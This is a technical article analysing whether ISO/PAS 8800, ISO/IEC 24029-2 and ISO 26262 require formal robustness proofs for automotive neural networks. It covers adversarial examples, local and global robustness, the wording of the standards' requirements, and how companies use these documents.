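# Formal robustness verification as safety evidence in ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029-2 and German automotive AI assurance projects

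## Background: proofs about neural networks and the language of safety standards

Formal robustness verification uses mathematical proof to show that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every input in a defined set, whereas testing shows what the network does only on the inputs the testers chose. Engineers have long applied formal methods to conventional software. Their use of these methods on neural networks is more recent and, according to the international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), "still an active field of investigation".

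Suppose a supplier has trained a network that finds pedestrians, vehicles and signs in images from a car's front camera. BSI, the British standards body, works through an object detector of roughly this kind in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025). Before the carmaker can sell vehicles with the network, somebody has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier already has test results on many thousands of images. The practical question for the car industry is whether the safety case also needs a mathematical proof of robustness.

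Part of the answer is technical and concerns what a proof would add to the test results. The rest depends on the exact wording of the standards, because a single auxiliary verb can determine whether a document requires a proof.

### What a network computes, and why small changes matter

A trained network is a function. An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), computes a score f₁(x), …, f_K(x) for each of K classes, and returns the class with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, and once they are fixed, the same image always gives the same output. An object detector is also a function, but it returns boxes as well as labels.

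This construction does not guarantee that two nearly identical images get the same label, as a simple case shows. Let g(x) be the car score minus the truck score, and suppose that g is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values. Suppose they are scaled to run from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.001, and every value changes by one brightness level out of 255, which is too little for a person to notice. If every change lowers g, the total drop is 921,600 × 0.001 / 255, or about 3.6. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and g typically shifts by about 0.004, which is 960 times smaller. So an image on which "car" leads by 2 will keep its label under practically any random noise of this strength, but the right pattern of equally faint changes will flip the label to "truck". Researchers call an input that somebody has altered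 in this way an adversarial example.

Real networks are more complex than a single weighted sum, but a network whose non-linear function only replaces negative numbers with zero is piecewise linear, so the same calculation applies within each piece.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 considers robustness to natural as well as adversarial variation. Its example for self-driving vehicles is the changing weather, pollution and lighting in front of the cameras. Rain or low sun alters many pixels together, in patterns that random pixel noise does not reproduce.

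### Testing, estimating and proving

A test shows only what output a network gave for one input. One failed test is enough to refute a claim that the network is robust over a set of inputs, but passed tests prove the claim only if they cover every input in the set. This is infeasible even for tiny images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

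Statistical estimation draws inputs at random from a stated distribution and infers a failure rate. If 3,000 independent draws produce no failure, the supplier can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, since at a rate of 0.1% that many draws would all succeed only about one time in twenty. This is often the more useful result, because risk depends on how often failures occur. However, it holds only for the sampled distribution, and failures may still exist inside the set. In the car-and-truck example, random noise would produce no failures for the image with a lead of 2, although a failing image lies one brightness level away.

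Formal verification covers the whole set without testing individual altered images. For the weighted sum, the proof is short. Changing each value by at most one brightness level can shift the lead by no more than 3.6, so an image on which "car" leads by 5 keeps its label throughout the set. For the image with a lead of 2, the same calculation gives a counterexample (leaving aside pixels that are already fully dark or fully bright). Stacked non-linear layers make the calculation much harder and require specialised tools, which cannot always determine whether the label holds. ISO/IEC 24029-2 therefore allows for three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. An inconclusive result is not evidence for or against robustness.

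The standard's introduction distinguishes between the methods in much the same way. Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, still in preparation, will cover the statistical methods.

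A proof about a neural network covers one property, one set of inputs and one set of weights, so it no longer applies if the supplier retrains the network. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task, changes the weights and so makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. They also hold that formal proofs of AI safety "cannot be expected at this stage" for the complex architectures now common in automated driving. They mean the safety of the whole system, whose behaviour depends on the data it meets on the road. Tools can sometimes prove a much narrower claim, such as that one image keeps its label under faint changes. The warning is still relevant to anyone who hopes that such a robustness proof will settle the safety case.

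### Local and global robustness

The modest claim has a standard form. Choose an image x and a tolerance ε, and let B(x) be the set of all images x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x′ in B(x): argmax_k f_k(x′) = argmax_k f_k(x),

where argmax_k stands for the class k with the highest score. In words, every image in the set gets the same label as the original. An equivalent form is often easier to prove. If c is the label of x, then f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) has to stay above zero for every other class j and every x′ in the set. That difference is the "lead" of the earlier example.

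B(x) can also be defined by changes other than a box of pixel changes. In an example from ISO/IEC 24029-2, it contains all images that result from rotating a picture of a car by up to 5 degrees. The standard also starts from an image that the network has classified correctly, because the formula only requires the label to stay the same. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a proof of local robustness shows that it makes the same mistake for every image in B(x).

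Local properties are tied to their sample. A supplier who proves one for 10,000 test images has 10,000 separate theorems and no theorem about the next image the camera takes. Global properties hold over all permitted inputs. Requiring the local property at every conceivable image would not work as a global property, because if a picture of a car gradually changes into a picture of a truck, the label has to switch at some point between two almost identical images.

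A useful global property needs some other description of which inputs are valid and what the network should do with them. The standard's example is collision avoidance for aircraft, where each input has its own meaning, such as a distance or a speed, and an engineer can specify the range of values expected in operation. A single pixel has no such meaning. ISO/IEC acknowledges that this makes global properties harder to specify and that local properties are the more common target. For a camera network, "a proof of robustness" will nearly always mean a collection of local proofs.

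### Four documents

The ISO 26262 series, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers only hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, for instance because a memory cell fails or a programmer makes a mistake.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the specification had a gap or because the system worked as built but did not perform well enough. Most robustness questions fall under this standard, since a network can lose a pedestrian after a slight change of light even when its hardware and software are working correctly.

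ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors or extends both of these for AI elements in series-production vehicles. ISO concluded that detailed requirements were not possible because AI applications vary so widely and the state of the art moves so quickly. The document instead concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, so suppliers will not find an acceptable failure rate or a fixed list of proofs in it.

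ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes from a different committee, which covers artificial intelligence in general, and its examples include medical scans as well as cars. According to its scope clause, it provides methodology for using formal methods to assess robustness. It is written for people who have already decided to produce proofs and need to know how.

### What kind of document, and who has to follow it

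ISO and IEC publish a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) when the market urgently needs a document and a full International Standard would take too long. Under the current procedural rules, Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a PAS needs only one eight-week ballot and a simple majority of the votes cast by the committee's participating national bodies. An International Standard needs two-thirds of those bodies' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Within six years, the committee must convert a PAS into another type of document, or ISO withdraws it.

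ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024, so its six years run out at the end of 2030. ISO's catalogue marks the document "to be revised", and its replacement, a multi-part International Standard called *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, entered the committee's work programme on 7 October 2026. ISO plans a first part on vocabulary and concepts and a second on general requirements, with later parts for particular methods such as machine learning. ISO 21448 also replaced a PAS, published in 2019, which ISO withdrew on 30 June 2022, just as the full standard came out. A supplier who starts a vehicle programme now could well finish it after the wording of the standard has changed.

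ISO is also preparing two technical reports, both begun in June 2026. One is *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and the other will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. They may influence practice, but they cannot require proofs, because the Directives bar technical reports from containing requirements, recommendations or permissions.

A PAS faces a lower bar than a standard, but its provisions can be just as binding on those who adopt it. ISO/IEC (2021) state in their drafting rules (Part 2 of the Directives) that a document imposes no obligation on anyone by itself, but that legislation or a contract can impose one by referring to it. A supplier is more likely to be bound by a contract than by legislation. If the carmaker's purchase terms call for conformity with ISO/PAS 8800, the supplier must meet every requirement in it.

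### Shall, should, may and can

The drafting rules for standards assign each verb a fixed meaning, so the verb shows how binding a sentence is. ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses four of these verbs within a few pages.

| Verb | Type of provision | Effect on a claim of conformity | Example from ISO/IEC 24029-2, in paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shall | Requirement | No deviation | To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, the user shall express a stability property |
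| should | Recommendation | A particularly suitable course; others stay open | Training data should represent the data that the network will meet in use |
| may | Permission | Freedom to do it or leave it | The user may compare models by means of a stability criterion |
| can | Possibility or capability | None; a statement of fact | Formal methods can check a stability criterion |

A stability property is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input varies. A stability criterion is the rule for determining whether the output stays the same over a whole domain of inputs. "Must" refers only to constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature or the laws of a particular country.

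Although the standard is about formal methods and uses "shall", it does not make them compulsory, as the first and last rows show. The "shall" applies only to someone who has set out to prove something. The sentence about formal methods uses "can", which expresses neither a recommendation nor a permission.

Whether a statement in a standard is a requirement depends on its position as well as its verb. Notes and examples are not allowed to contain requirements. An informative annex gives additional information, and users can claim conformity without following an optional test method it sets out, even if that method uses "shall" throughout. All eight annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 are informative, including the example of an assurance argument and the catalogue of architectural and development measures.

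However, a supplier that conforms to a standard may still face liability. KANBrief (2015), the newsletter of the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, warned that users can ignore recommendations in an informative annex and still comply, but a judge or contractual partner might later decide that they should have known and followed them. The article comments on drafting practice and cites no court ruling. Still, its warning is a good reason for the supplier to record why it left out a recommended method.

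### Required, complementary and optional evidence

A proof in the supplier's safety case is required evidence if the supplier cannot claim conformity to a document without it. It is optional if the supplier can leave it out without breaching the document. Evidence that a document only recommends is therefore optional, though an assessor can reasonably ask why it is missing. A proof that is optional under ISO/PAS 8800 can still be required by a contract.

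Complementary evidence adds support that other methods cannot give, but does not replace them. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes formal methods as complementary in this sense to other methods of building trust in a network's robustness.

"Required" and "optional" describe whether there is an obligation to provide evidence, whereas "complementary" describes what the evidence adds to other evidence. One method can therefore be both complementary and optional. Suppose the supplier's tests show a low failure rate across thousands of road scenes, and a proof shows that no brightness change of up to two levels can change the label on any of 500 critical images. The proof is complementary because neither method can establish the other's result. It is also optional if no document or contract calls for it. If the carmaker writes it into the contract next year, the proof will become required, but what it adds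 to the tests will stay the same.

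## What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of verification

To conform to ISO/PAS 8800, a supplier must verify and test the camera network. The requirements that BSI has restated do not include mathematical proof of any of the network's properties.

According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils its specified requirements. This is far broader than formal verification, because test logs, review records and proofs can all serve as objective evidence. An instruction to verify the network therefore leaves the method open unless another provision narrows the choice.

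### The requirements in Clause 12

Clause 12 covers the verification and validation of an AI system, which performs a vehicle function and consists of one or more AI components. In the running example, the trained network is an AI component, and the AI system also includes the software that prepares its input images.

ISO sells the full text, but Hawkins (2025) restates this clause's requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Richard Hawkins, who specialises in safety cases at the University of York, wrote the report for BSI and sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee behind the specification. He lists eight requirements, each worded with "shall". The right-hand column adds what a robustness proof could contribute.

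| Requirement, in paraphrase | Contribution of a robustness proof |
| --- | --- |
| Verify the AI system to provide evidence that it conforms to its AI safety requirements, and confidence that it has no unintended functionality or properties | Direct, for the inputs that the proof covers |
| Test the integrated AI system and every AI component that allows stand-alone testing | None; a proof is not a test |
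| Derive component test cases by best practice, including a suitable combination of methods from ISO 26262-6 | Indirect; a counterexample can become a test case |
| Give each component test case pass/fail criteria | None |
| Use test cases that adequately verify the component's safety requirements within the specified input space | Indirect; a proof can extend a test result to nearly identical inputs |
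| Specify the steps for integrating the components | None |
| Verify that the integrated system conforms to its architectural design and satisfies its AI safety requirements | Small; most proofs cover the network alone |
| Confirm, in safety validation, that the AI system fulfils its allocated safety requirements as part of the larger system | None |

A proof contributes most directly to the evidence of conformity and to confidence that no unintended functionality is present, such as a pedestrian detector reacting to an empty zebra crossing. A proof could exclude such reactions for a whole set of inputs, but the requirement is only for confidence and does not specify a method.

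ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly requires testing. Even a supplier with a robustness proof for every critical image still has to test the network and then the integrated system.

Clause 12 borrows four methods for deriving test cases: analysis of the requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing. For the camera network, analysis of the requirements would produce a test for each stated condition, such as detection in rain. Equivalence classes group inputs that the tester expects the software to treat alike, so a few images of light rain in daylight can represent all such images. Boundary values are the extremes, such as the heaviest rain in the operational design domain (ODD), the set of road, weather and traffic conditions in which the function is meant to work. In error guessing, testers use their experience to pick cases that are likely to fail, such as pedestrians half hidden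 behind parked vans.

Engineers developed these methods for conventional software, where inputs in the same class often follow the same path through the code. With a neural network, however, two images one brightness level apart can get different labels, as in the car-and-truck example, even though any sensible scheme would put them in the same class. A local robustness proof shows that the label stays the same throughout a small set around one image, so the result of testing that image also holds for its nearest neighbours. The proof does not cover the whole class of light rain in daylight, which is vastly larger than that set.

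### How complete the list is

Hawkins's list does not include formal verification, but the list may be incomplete, because Hawkins warns that the worked example does not address every requirement in the specification. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), counts 49 requirements, all in Clauses 7 to 15. This count helps in judging how much Hawkins's list may omit.

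Hawkins lists 29 provisions: six from Clause 9, eight from Clause 10, seven from Clause 11 and eight from Clause 12. If both counts divide the text in the same way, 20 remain. Those 20 could easily come from the five clauses that Hawkins does not restate, which cover safety management, assurance arguments, safety analysis, operation and software tools. The Clause 12 list may well be complete, but the counts cannot confirm this because one author may have split a compound provision that the other counted once.

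A compulsory proof would also be hard to reconcile with the document's introduction, which rules out detailed requirements on process or product. The best-supported reading is therefore that ISO/PAS 8800 requires testing and leaves formal verification optional. It relies on a restatement by a well-placed expert, so an assessor who has to sign off on this reading should check the licensed text.

### The grade for formal verification in ISO 26262-6

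Clause 12 takes its methods for deriving test cases from Clause 9 of ISO 26262-6, the software part of the functional safety standard. That clause also lists formal verification in a table of methods for verifying software units, the smallest pieces of software that engineers verify separately. How strongly the standard recommends it depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D. The level reflects how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it.

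ISO 26262-6 recommends formal verification of software units at ASIL C and D, one grade below "highly recommended", and makes no recommendation for or against it at ASIL A and B. The standard requires a suitable combination of methods and a rationale for the choice, so even an ASIL D project can conform without formal verification if it justifies the methods it uses instead. The catalogue summary of DTS 42119-3, an ISO/IEC draft on verifying AI systems (2025), lists ISO 26262 among the standards that recommend formal verification for safety-critical software, but for software units this is true only at ASIL C and D.

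As Hawkins restates the requirement, ISO/PAS 8800 borrows only the methods for deriving test cases and does not extend the table of verification methods to AI components. That table still applies to the conventional software around the network. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that AI models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while other components, such as a conventional pre-processing step, stay under ISO 26262 even when they belong to the AI system. At ASIL D, formal verification is therefore recommended for the code that scales the camera image, but there is no known equivalent recommendation for the network that receives the image.

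According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, some AI technology is simple enough for ISO 26262 alone to suffice. The ASIL grades would then apply directly. A deep network that processes camera images is unlikely to be that simple.

A network can also fall outside the ASIL grading. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm analyse a perception module that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. Because the driver remains responsible, the hazard analysis under ISO 26262 gives the module no ASIL, only the rating QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality processes suffice. Under ISO 21448, however, the module presents a hazard because it could wrongly permit hands-off driving on a road close to a motorway. They conclude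 that ISO/PAS 8800 then applies. A supplier of such a module would have to meet Clause 12 without an ASIL-based grade for formal verification to refer to.

### What Annex C can change

Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. It is informative, so it sets no requirements. ISO's draft of August 2024 divides it into tailoring for ISO 26262-4, which covers the system level, and tailoring for ISO 26262-6, which takes up most of the annex. The annex is the first place to look for how the formal verification grade carries over to a trained network, but neither Hawkins nor Skoglund and colleagues report what it concludes on this point.

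The grade is hard to carry over because ISO 26262-6 grades the verification of software units, and a trained network consists of layers and often millions of weights, with no obvious units. Annex F, also informative, covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks.

The choice of unit affects what a proof would show. If the unit is the code that multiplies inputs by weights, formal verification can establish that the code calculates correctly, but not that the weights give a pedestrian the right label when the light changes. Only a proof of the right label would be a robustness proof. Either proof could appear in a safety case as "formal verification at ASIL D", so an assessor should ask which one the supplier means.

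### Methods for testing the AI component

Sub-clause 12.5.3, *Methods for testing the AI component*, is the most likely place for a provision that would contradict the reading so far. It is in the body of the document, where a "shall" would bind the supplier. The available descriptions suggest it offers a choice of test methods.

Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a clause-by-clause summary from an engineering software company, describes the methods in Clause 12 as suggestions. Its examples are synthetic test cases, expert knowledge and robustness testing. They don't include formal methods, although Gabriel Pedroza, who wrote the summary, works with formal methods and would have had reason to mention them. But the summary presents its list as open-ended, so the omission is only weak evidence that Clause 12 leaves them out.

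Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, give a longer list of test methods for AI systems. It overlaps with the Ansys summary, though they do not attribute it to 12.5.3. Three entries are relevant to robustness:

- Robustness testing applies noise or other disturbances to the input and measures how well the model copes.
- Statistical testing evaluates measures such as precision and recall with a stated confidence interval.
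- Gradient-based search analyses the model itself to guide the choice of test cases.

Gradient-based search comes closest to formal verification. In the car-and-truck example, the gradient shows whether increasing each pixel value favours "car" or "truck", so the search finds the failing pattern at once. But in a network with many layers, the gradient changes with the input, and the search can miss a failure. Finding no failure this way is stronger evidence than finding none with random noise, but as a test it cannot prove that no failure exists.

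Skoglund and colleagues argue that most AI models are too opaque for formal methods to show whether they fulfil their safety requirements. Like the warning by Ullrich and colleagues, this is right about broad requirements but too sweeping for narrow ones.

Their own case study is also better suited to proofs than a camera-based one would be. It concerns a network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery from sensor readings with a physical meaning, so an engineer could state a global property, as in ISO/IEC's aircraft example. The researchers instead used fault injection, feeding deliberately corrupted sensor values to the network and observing the effect. Their main protection against a dangerous error is a simple conventional monitor that can block the network's output, and ISO 26262 applies to that monitor in full.

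Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, a vendor's guide, goes further than either of these accounts. It says the specification has no AI-specific verification methods and metrics like those in VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule. Taken literally, this conflicts with the title of 12.5.3 and with Annex H, which covers typical performance metrics for machine learning. The claim makes more sense if it means that the specification covers methods and metrics in less detail than the German rule.

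### Robustness in Annexes D and G, and the link to ISO/IEC 24029

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) report in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* that ISO/PAS 8800 groups the safety-related properties of AI systems by scope, with robustness among the properties of the model, alongside generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. They say that, against weaknesses of this kind, the specification recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of images to the training data.

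This is the subject of Annex D, *Detailed considerations on safety-related properties of AI systems*, which Pavlitska and colleagues do not cite. They also date the specification to 2022, two years too early, so their summary is useful for finding the relevant text but cannot replace it. The summary does agree with the other accounts that the method for robustness is testing.

Annex G lists architectural and development measures. In the August 2024 draft, nine of these are training measures, including transfer learning, data augmentation and *Robust learning* (G.4.2). Robust learning aims to make a network less sensitive to changes in its input, for example by training it on adversarial examples. A supplier who has used it still needs to verify the resulting network to show that it is robust.

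A proof could help close that gap. Clause 10, as Hawkins restates it, requires the supplier to argue that the chosen combination of measures is effective. Suppose a tool can prove a two-level brightness tolerance for 300 of 500 critical images before robust training and for 450 afterwards. The increase is evidence that the training worked, at least for that kind of change. The specification leaves open whether proofs, test results or both support the argument.

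ISO/PAS 8800 is only loosely connected to ISO/IEC 24029. Its introduction gives ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 as an example of other AI documents that "can be used" for additional guidance on safety-related properties. That technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021) is Part 1 of the series on the robustness of neural networks and surveys statistical and formal methods. One goal of the formal methods is to find the largest space around an input in which the network withstands perturbation.

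The introduction does not mention ISO/IEC 24029-2, although that part was published more than a year before ISO/PAS 8800. Neither part of ISO/IEC 24029 is in the table that explains how ISO/PAS 8800 relates to other publications on AI safety. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so the omission is not a rejection. But the introduction uses only the verb "can", so it offers suppliers a route to formal methods without requiring them to take it.

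An assessor with a licensed copy can resolve the remaining doubts by checking six places. The numbers C.3 and G.4.2 come from the August 2024 draft.

| Place | Subject | Force | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause 2, page 1 | Normative references | Binding where the text cites a listed document as a requirement | ISO/IEC 24029-2 in the list |
| 12.3, from page 78 | General requirements for verification and validation | Binding where it uses "shall" | Any "shall" attached to formal verification |
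| 12.5.3, from page 86 | Methods for testing the AI component | Binding where it uses "shall" | Formal methods in the list, and the verb that introduces them |
| C.3, in the annex from page 130 | Tailoring of ISO 26262-6 for machine learning | Informative | The treatment of formal verification of software units |
| Annex D, from page 137 | Safety-related properties | Informative | The meaning of robustness and any reference to ISO/IEC 24029 |
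| G.4.2, in the annex from page 147 | Robust learning | Informative | Any link between robust training and proofs |

### When the supplier's own requirement calls for a proof

Clause 12 requires evidence that the AI system conforms to its AI safety requirements, which the supplier refines for each project under Clause 9. The wording of those requirements determines what evidence is sufficient, so a supplier can write requirements that call for proofs even though the specification does not.

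Suppose the network must miss no more than one in 1,000 pedestrians within 50 metres in rain. Statistical testing can support a claim about this failure rate, but no collection of local proofs can, because they do not show how often the network will encounter images on which it fails on the road.

Suppose the requirement is that brightness changes of up to two levels must not alter the label on any of 500 critical images. If the pixels can change independently, the supplier needs a proof for each image, although ISO/PAS 8800 does not itself require one.

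The second wording also has consequences if verification fails. Hawkins restates a Clause 9 requirement to identify and report to the team developing the larger system any case where the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements or fulfils them for only part of the input space. A single counterexample would trigger this duty, while an inconclusive result would leave the safety requirement without the evidence that Clause 12 demands. A supplier should therefore find out what the available tools can prove about the network before writing such a requirement.

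ISO/PAS 8800 appears to expect the statistical form. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the specification assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into verifiable performance requirements, such as error rates and probabilities, and assigned them to the AI component. The paper objects that this has not happened for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and the driver takes over on request. A robustness proof would not supply the missing target numbers.

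Abbaspour and colleagues use the statistical approach in their hands-off example. To meet their robustness requirement, the module must lose less than 1% of its accuracy under satellite positioning errors of up to 5 metres, noisy camera frames and light to moderate rain or fog. They propose to measure values such as this loss across many test scenarios, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. To support that target with 95% confidence from driving alone, a developer would need about three million kilometres without an event. If the estimated risk is too high, the developer tightens the requirements and repeats the process. Abbaspour and colleagues present this procedure, which contains no formal proof, as a way of following ISO/PAS 8800.

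### Revision status

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is still the only published edition. ISO considered publishing a second part, *General requirements*, as another publicly available specification but abandoned the proposal on 16 March 2026. The planned multi-part International Standard is effectively the successor.

The abandoned part would probably not have settled the question of proofs, because its scope statement focused on machine learning in general and excluded the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. A recommendation on formal verification would fit better in the later parts of the new series, which are planned to cover particular methods. Until they appear, a contract should cite the 2024 edition by its date so that both sides know which requirements apply.

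### Use in companies

To study how companies use the specification, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers about current practice, then asked six others to evaluate two planning aids they had based on the answers. Many participants were system or functional safety engineers, and the first twelve had a median of 25 years in the industry.

The main finding was that companies do not formally apply ISO/PAS 8800. Some participants had read or heard of it, but their organisations had no established process for conforming to it. The authors attribute this partly to the lack of a legal mandate and partly to the document's immaturity. One participant expected outside experts to criticise the text and a second version to follow, which gives companies a reason to delay investing in conformity.

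The interview participants described verification as a heavy documentation burden that leads to shortcuts. One industry researcher said that some companies claim compliance with ISO 26262 without doing the work. The researcher also doubted that anyone could maintain a full safety case through thousands of software updates. The same problem would arise for robustness proofs whenever an update changes the network's weights.

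The evidence is limited. Two thirds of the first group worked in Sweden and a quarter in Germany, and the study recorded what people said about their practice without observing it. Because so few participants had used ISO/PAS 8800, the study often used experience with ISO 26262 as a proxy. None of its four research questions concerned formal verification. It still suggests that a supplier cannot yet cite an established industry practice under ISO/PAS 8800 to justify either including proofs or leaving them out.

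## Stating a robustness property under ISO/IEC 24029-2

If the supplier's requirement or the carmaker's contract calls for a proof, someone must turn a sentence such as "faint changes must not hide a pedestrian" into a statement that a tool can prove or refute. Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers this step, and Clauses 6 and 7 cover choosing and running the tool.

The original proposal for ISO/IEC 24029-2 lists three questions for engineers who assess robustness formally: which property the system needs and how to translate it into provable terms, how to express the result at a higher level, and which formal method to use. Clause 5 helps mostly with translating the property into provable terms.

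### Whom the requirements bind

ISO/IEC 24029-2 states in its introduction that formal methods "can be complementary to other methods". This wording does not oblige anyone to add proofs to their tests. According to the standard's launch proposal, statistical and empirical methods help to build a first validation framework, and formal methods establish strong properties over whole domains.

The standard's requirements apply only to people who have already decided to take a particular action. The table lists the requirements in Clause 5 up to 5.4.1 and compares them with the draft that ISO/IEC put to a vote in 2022.

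| If the supplier decides to ... | the 2023 text requires the supplier to ... | Wording of the 2022 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| describe a domain | determine it by a set of clearly defined attributes | "needs to be", if the domain is to be of practical use |
| prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs | express a stability property | "shall", as in 2023 |
| write a stability criterion | define at least the domain value space, the output value space and the expected property | "shall", as in 2023 |
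| compare networks by a stability criterion | keep the task, the domain and the objective the same | "need to", for a fair comparison |
| use sensitivity analysis to find out whether a network stays bounded | carry out the analysis over a domain | "shall", without the condition "when used" |

The standard states the requirement on domains unconditionally, but its scope clause limits the whole document to the use of formal methods. A supplier who tests the camera network without using formal methods therefore has no reason to apply the requirement.

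The 2023 text is stricter than the draft on one point and narrower on another. The draft used "needs to", which is outside the fixed vocabulary of "shall", "should", "may" and "can", so it was unclear whether a supplier with a vaguely described domain could still claim conformity. Under the 2023 text, the supplier cannot. The draft could also be read as requiring sensitivity analysis from anyone who wanted to prove that a network stays bounded, whereas the published version only regulates how to do the analysis.

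The draft's introduction also listed "recommendations and requirements" on the use of formal methods among the document's contents. The published introduction omits that phrase, but the document still contains the requirements.

In 5.3.2, the standard recommends a stability criterion for any decision-making process that a neural network handles, such as classification. This is the closest it comes to recommending proofs. The criterion covers every input in the domain, so following the recommendation would in practice require a formal method for most sets of camera images. A supplier who claims to follow the standard can omit the criterion for a classifier and still conform, but an assessor can fairly ask why it is missing.

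*Artificial intelligence* (2025), ISO/IEC's draft DTS 42119-3 on verifying AI systems, lists ISO/IEC 24029-2 among the documents that recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. This overstates the case, at least for the introduction and Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 24029-2, which do not single out safety-critical systems. The recommendation in 5.3.2 would apply equally to other systems. The draft is also a weak authority, since ISO referred it back to the responsible committee in October 2025.

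### Defining the domain

A domain is the set of possible inputs to the network, characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute is a property that people or machines can distinguish quantitatively or qualitatively. Under the standard, a domain is bounded if it contains a finite number of objects.

A 640-by-480 colour image has 921,600 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256⁹²¹⁶⁰⁰ such images, a number with more than two million digits. This finite set is a bounded domain, but nearly all of its members are coloured noise that no camera will ever record. The supplier therefore needs attributes that restrict the domain to the images on which the network should work.

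ISO/IEC gives the example of a system that captures faces. The face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of it is typically visible, and performance degrades when the view moves more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. A supplier could describe pedestrians the same way, as at least 60 pixels tall and at least 70% visible, with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon. An assessor can check each condition against an image or its recording data. A description such as "good visibility" would not meet the requirement for clearly defined attributes.

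The attributes may look like those of the ODD, but an ODD describes conditions on the road, whereas a domain contains inputs to the network. Rain of 5 millimetres per hour is an ODD condition. A verification tool needs to know which pixel values that rain can produce. The standard's answer is to verify the network against "relevant proxy specifications", which are simpler descriptions that stand in for the real change. A proxy for changing light could be

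x′ⱼ = xⱼ + b for every pixel value j, with |b| ≤ 2/255,

which makes the whole image up to two brightness levels lighter or darker. A proof over this set shows nothing about dusk unless dusk affects the image in roughly this way. The supplier has to support that assumption with other evidence, such as recordings of the same scene in different light.

Two further recommendations are that the domain specification should be sufficient for the system to perform its tasks as intended, and that the robustness specification should bound the attributes. In the brightness example, the attribute is the offset b, which generates new images from an existing one. The bound on b limits how far the new images can differ from the original.

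### Choosing among four properties

Clause 5 describes the properties of stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, and ISO/IEC expects that others may emerge. One property may not be enough for the front camera's object detector, for example, because it returns both class labels and bounding boxes.

The supplier can state stability, the property that suits the labels, in a closed or an open-ended form. The closed form is about whether the output stays the same within a given limit, and the open-ended form is about how large the stable domain is. In the car-and-truck example, the proof for the image with a lead of 5 used the closed form, showing that the label is stable under changes of one brightness level. The open-ended form would give the largest tolerance, which is about 1.4 levels. This is the lead of 5 divided by 3.6, the most that one level can lower the lead. The closed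 form works well in a safety requirement because it gives a clear pass or fail. The open-ended form is more useful during development, when engineers want to know how much margin each image has.

Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes, and it suits numerical outputs such as the position of a box. If the car uses the lower edge of the box to estimate a pedestrian's distance, a useful property would be that brightness changes of up to two levels never move this edge by more than three pixels. *Süni intellekt (Sİ)* (2024), the identical edition from Azerbaijan's standards institute, AZSTAND, describes a sensitivity criterion as particularly suitable for regression and interpolation. The criterion defines at least the domain and the sensitivity thresholds to check, and usually takes the closed form. The Azerbaijani text uses the same verb form for "shall"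 and "should", so it does not show how binding each point is.

A sensitivity bound can also prove stability, as the limit on the shift in the lead did in the car-and-truck example.

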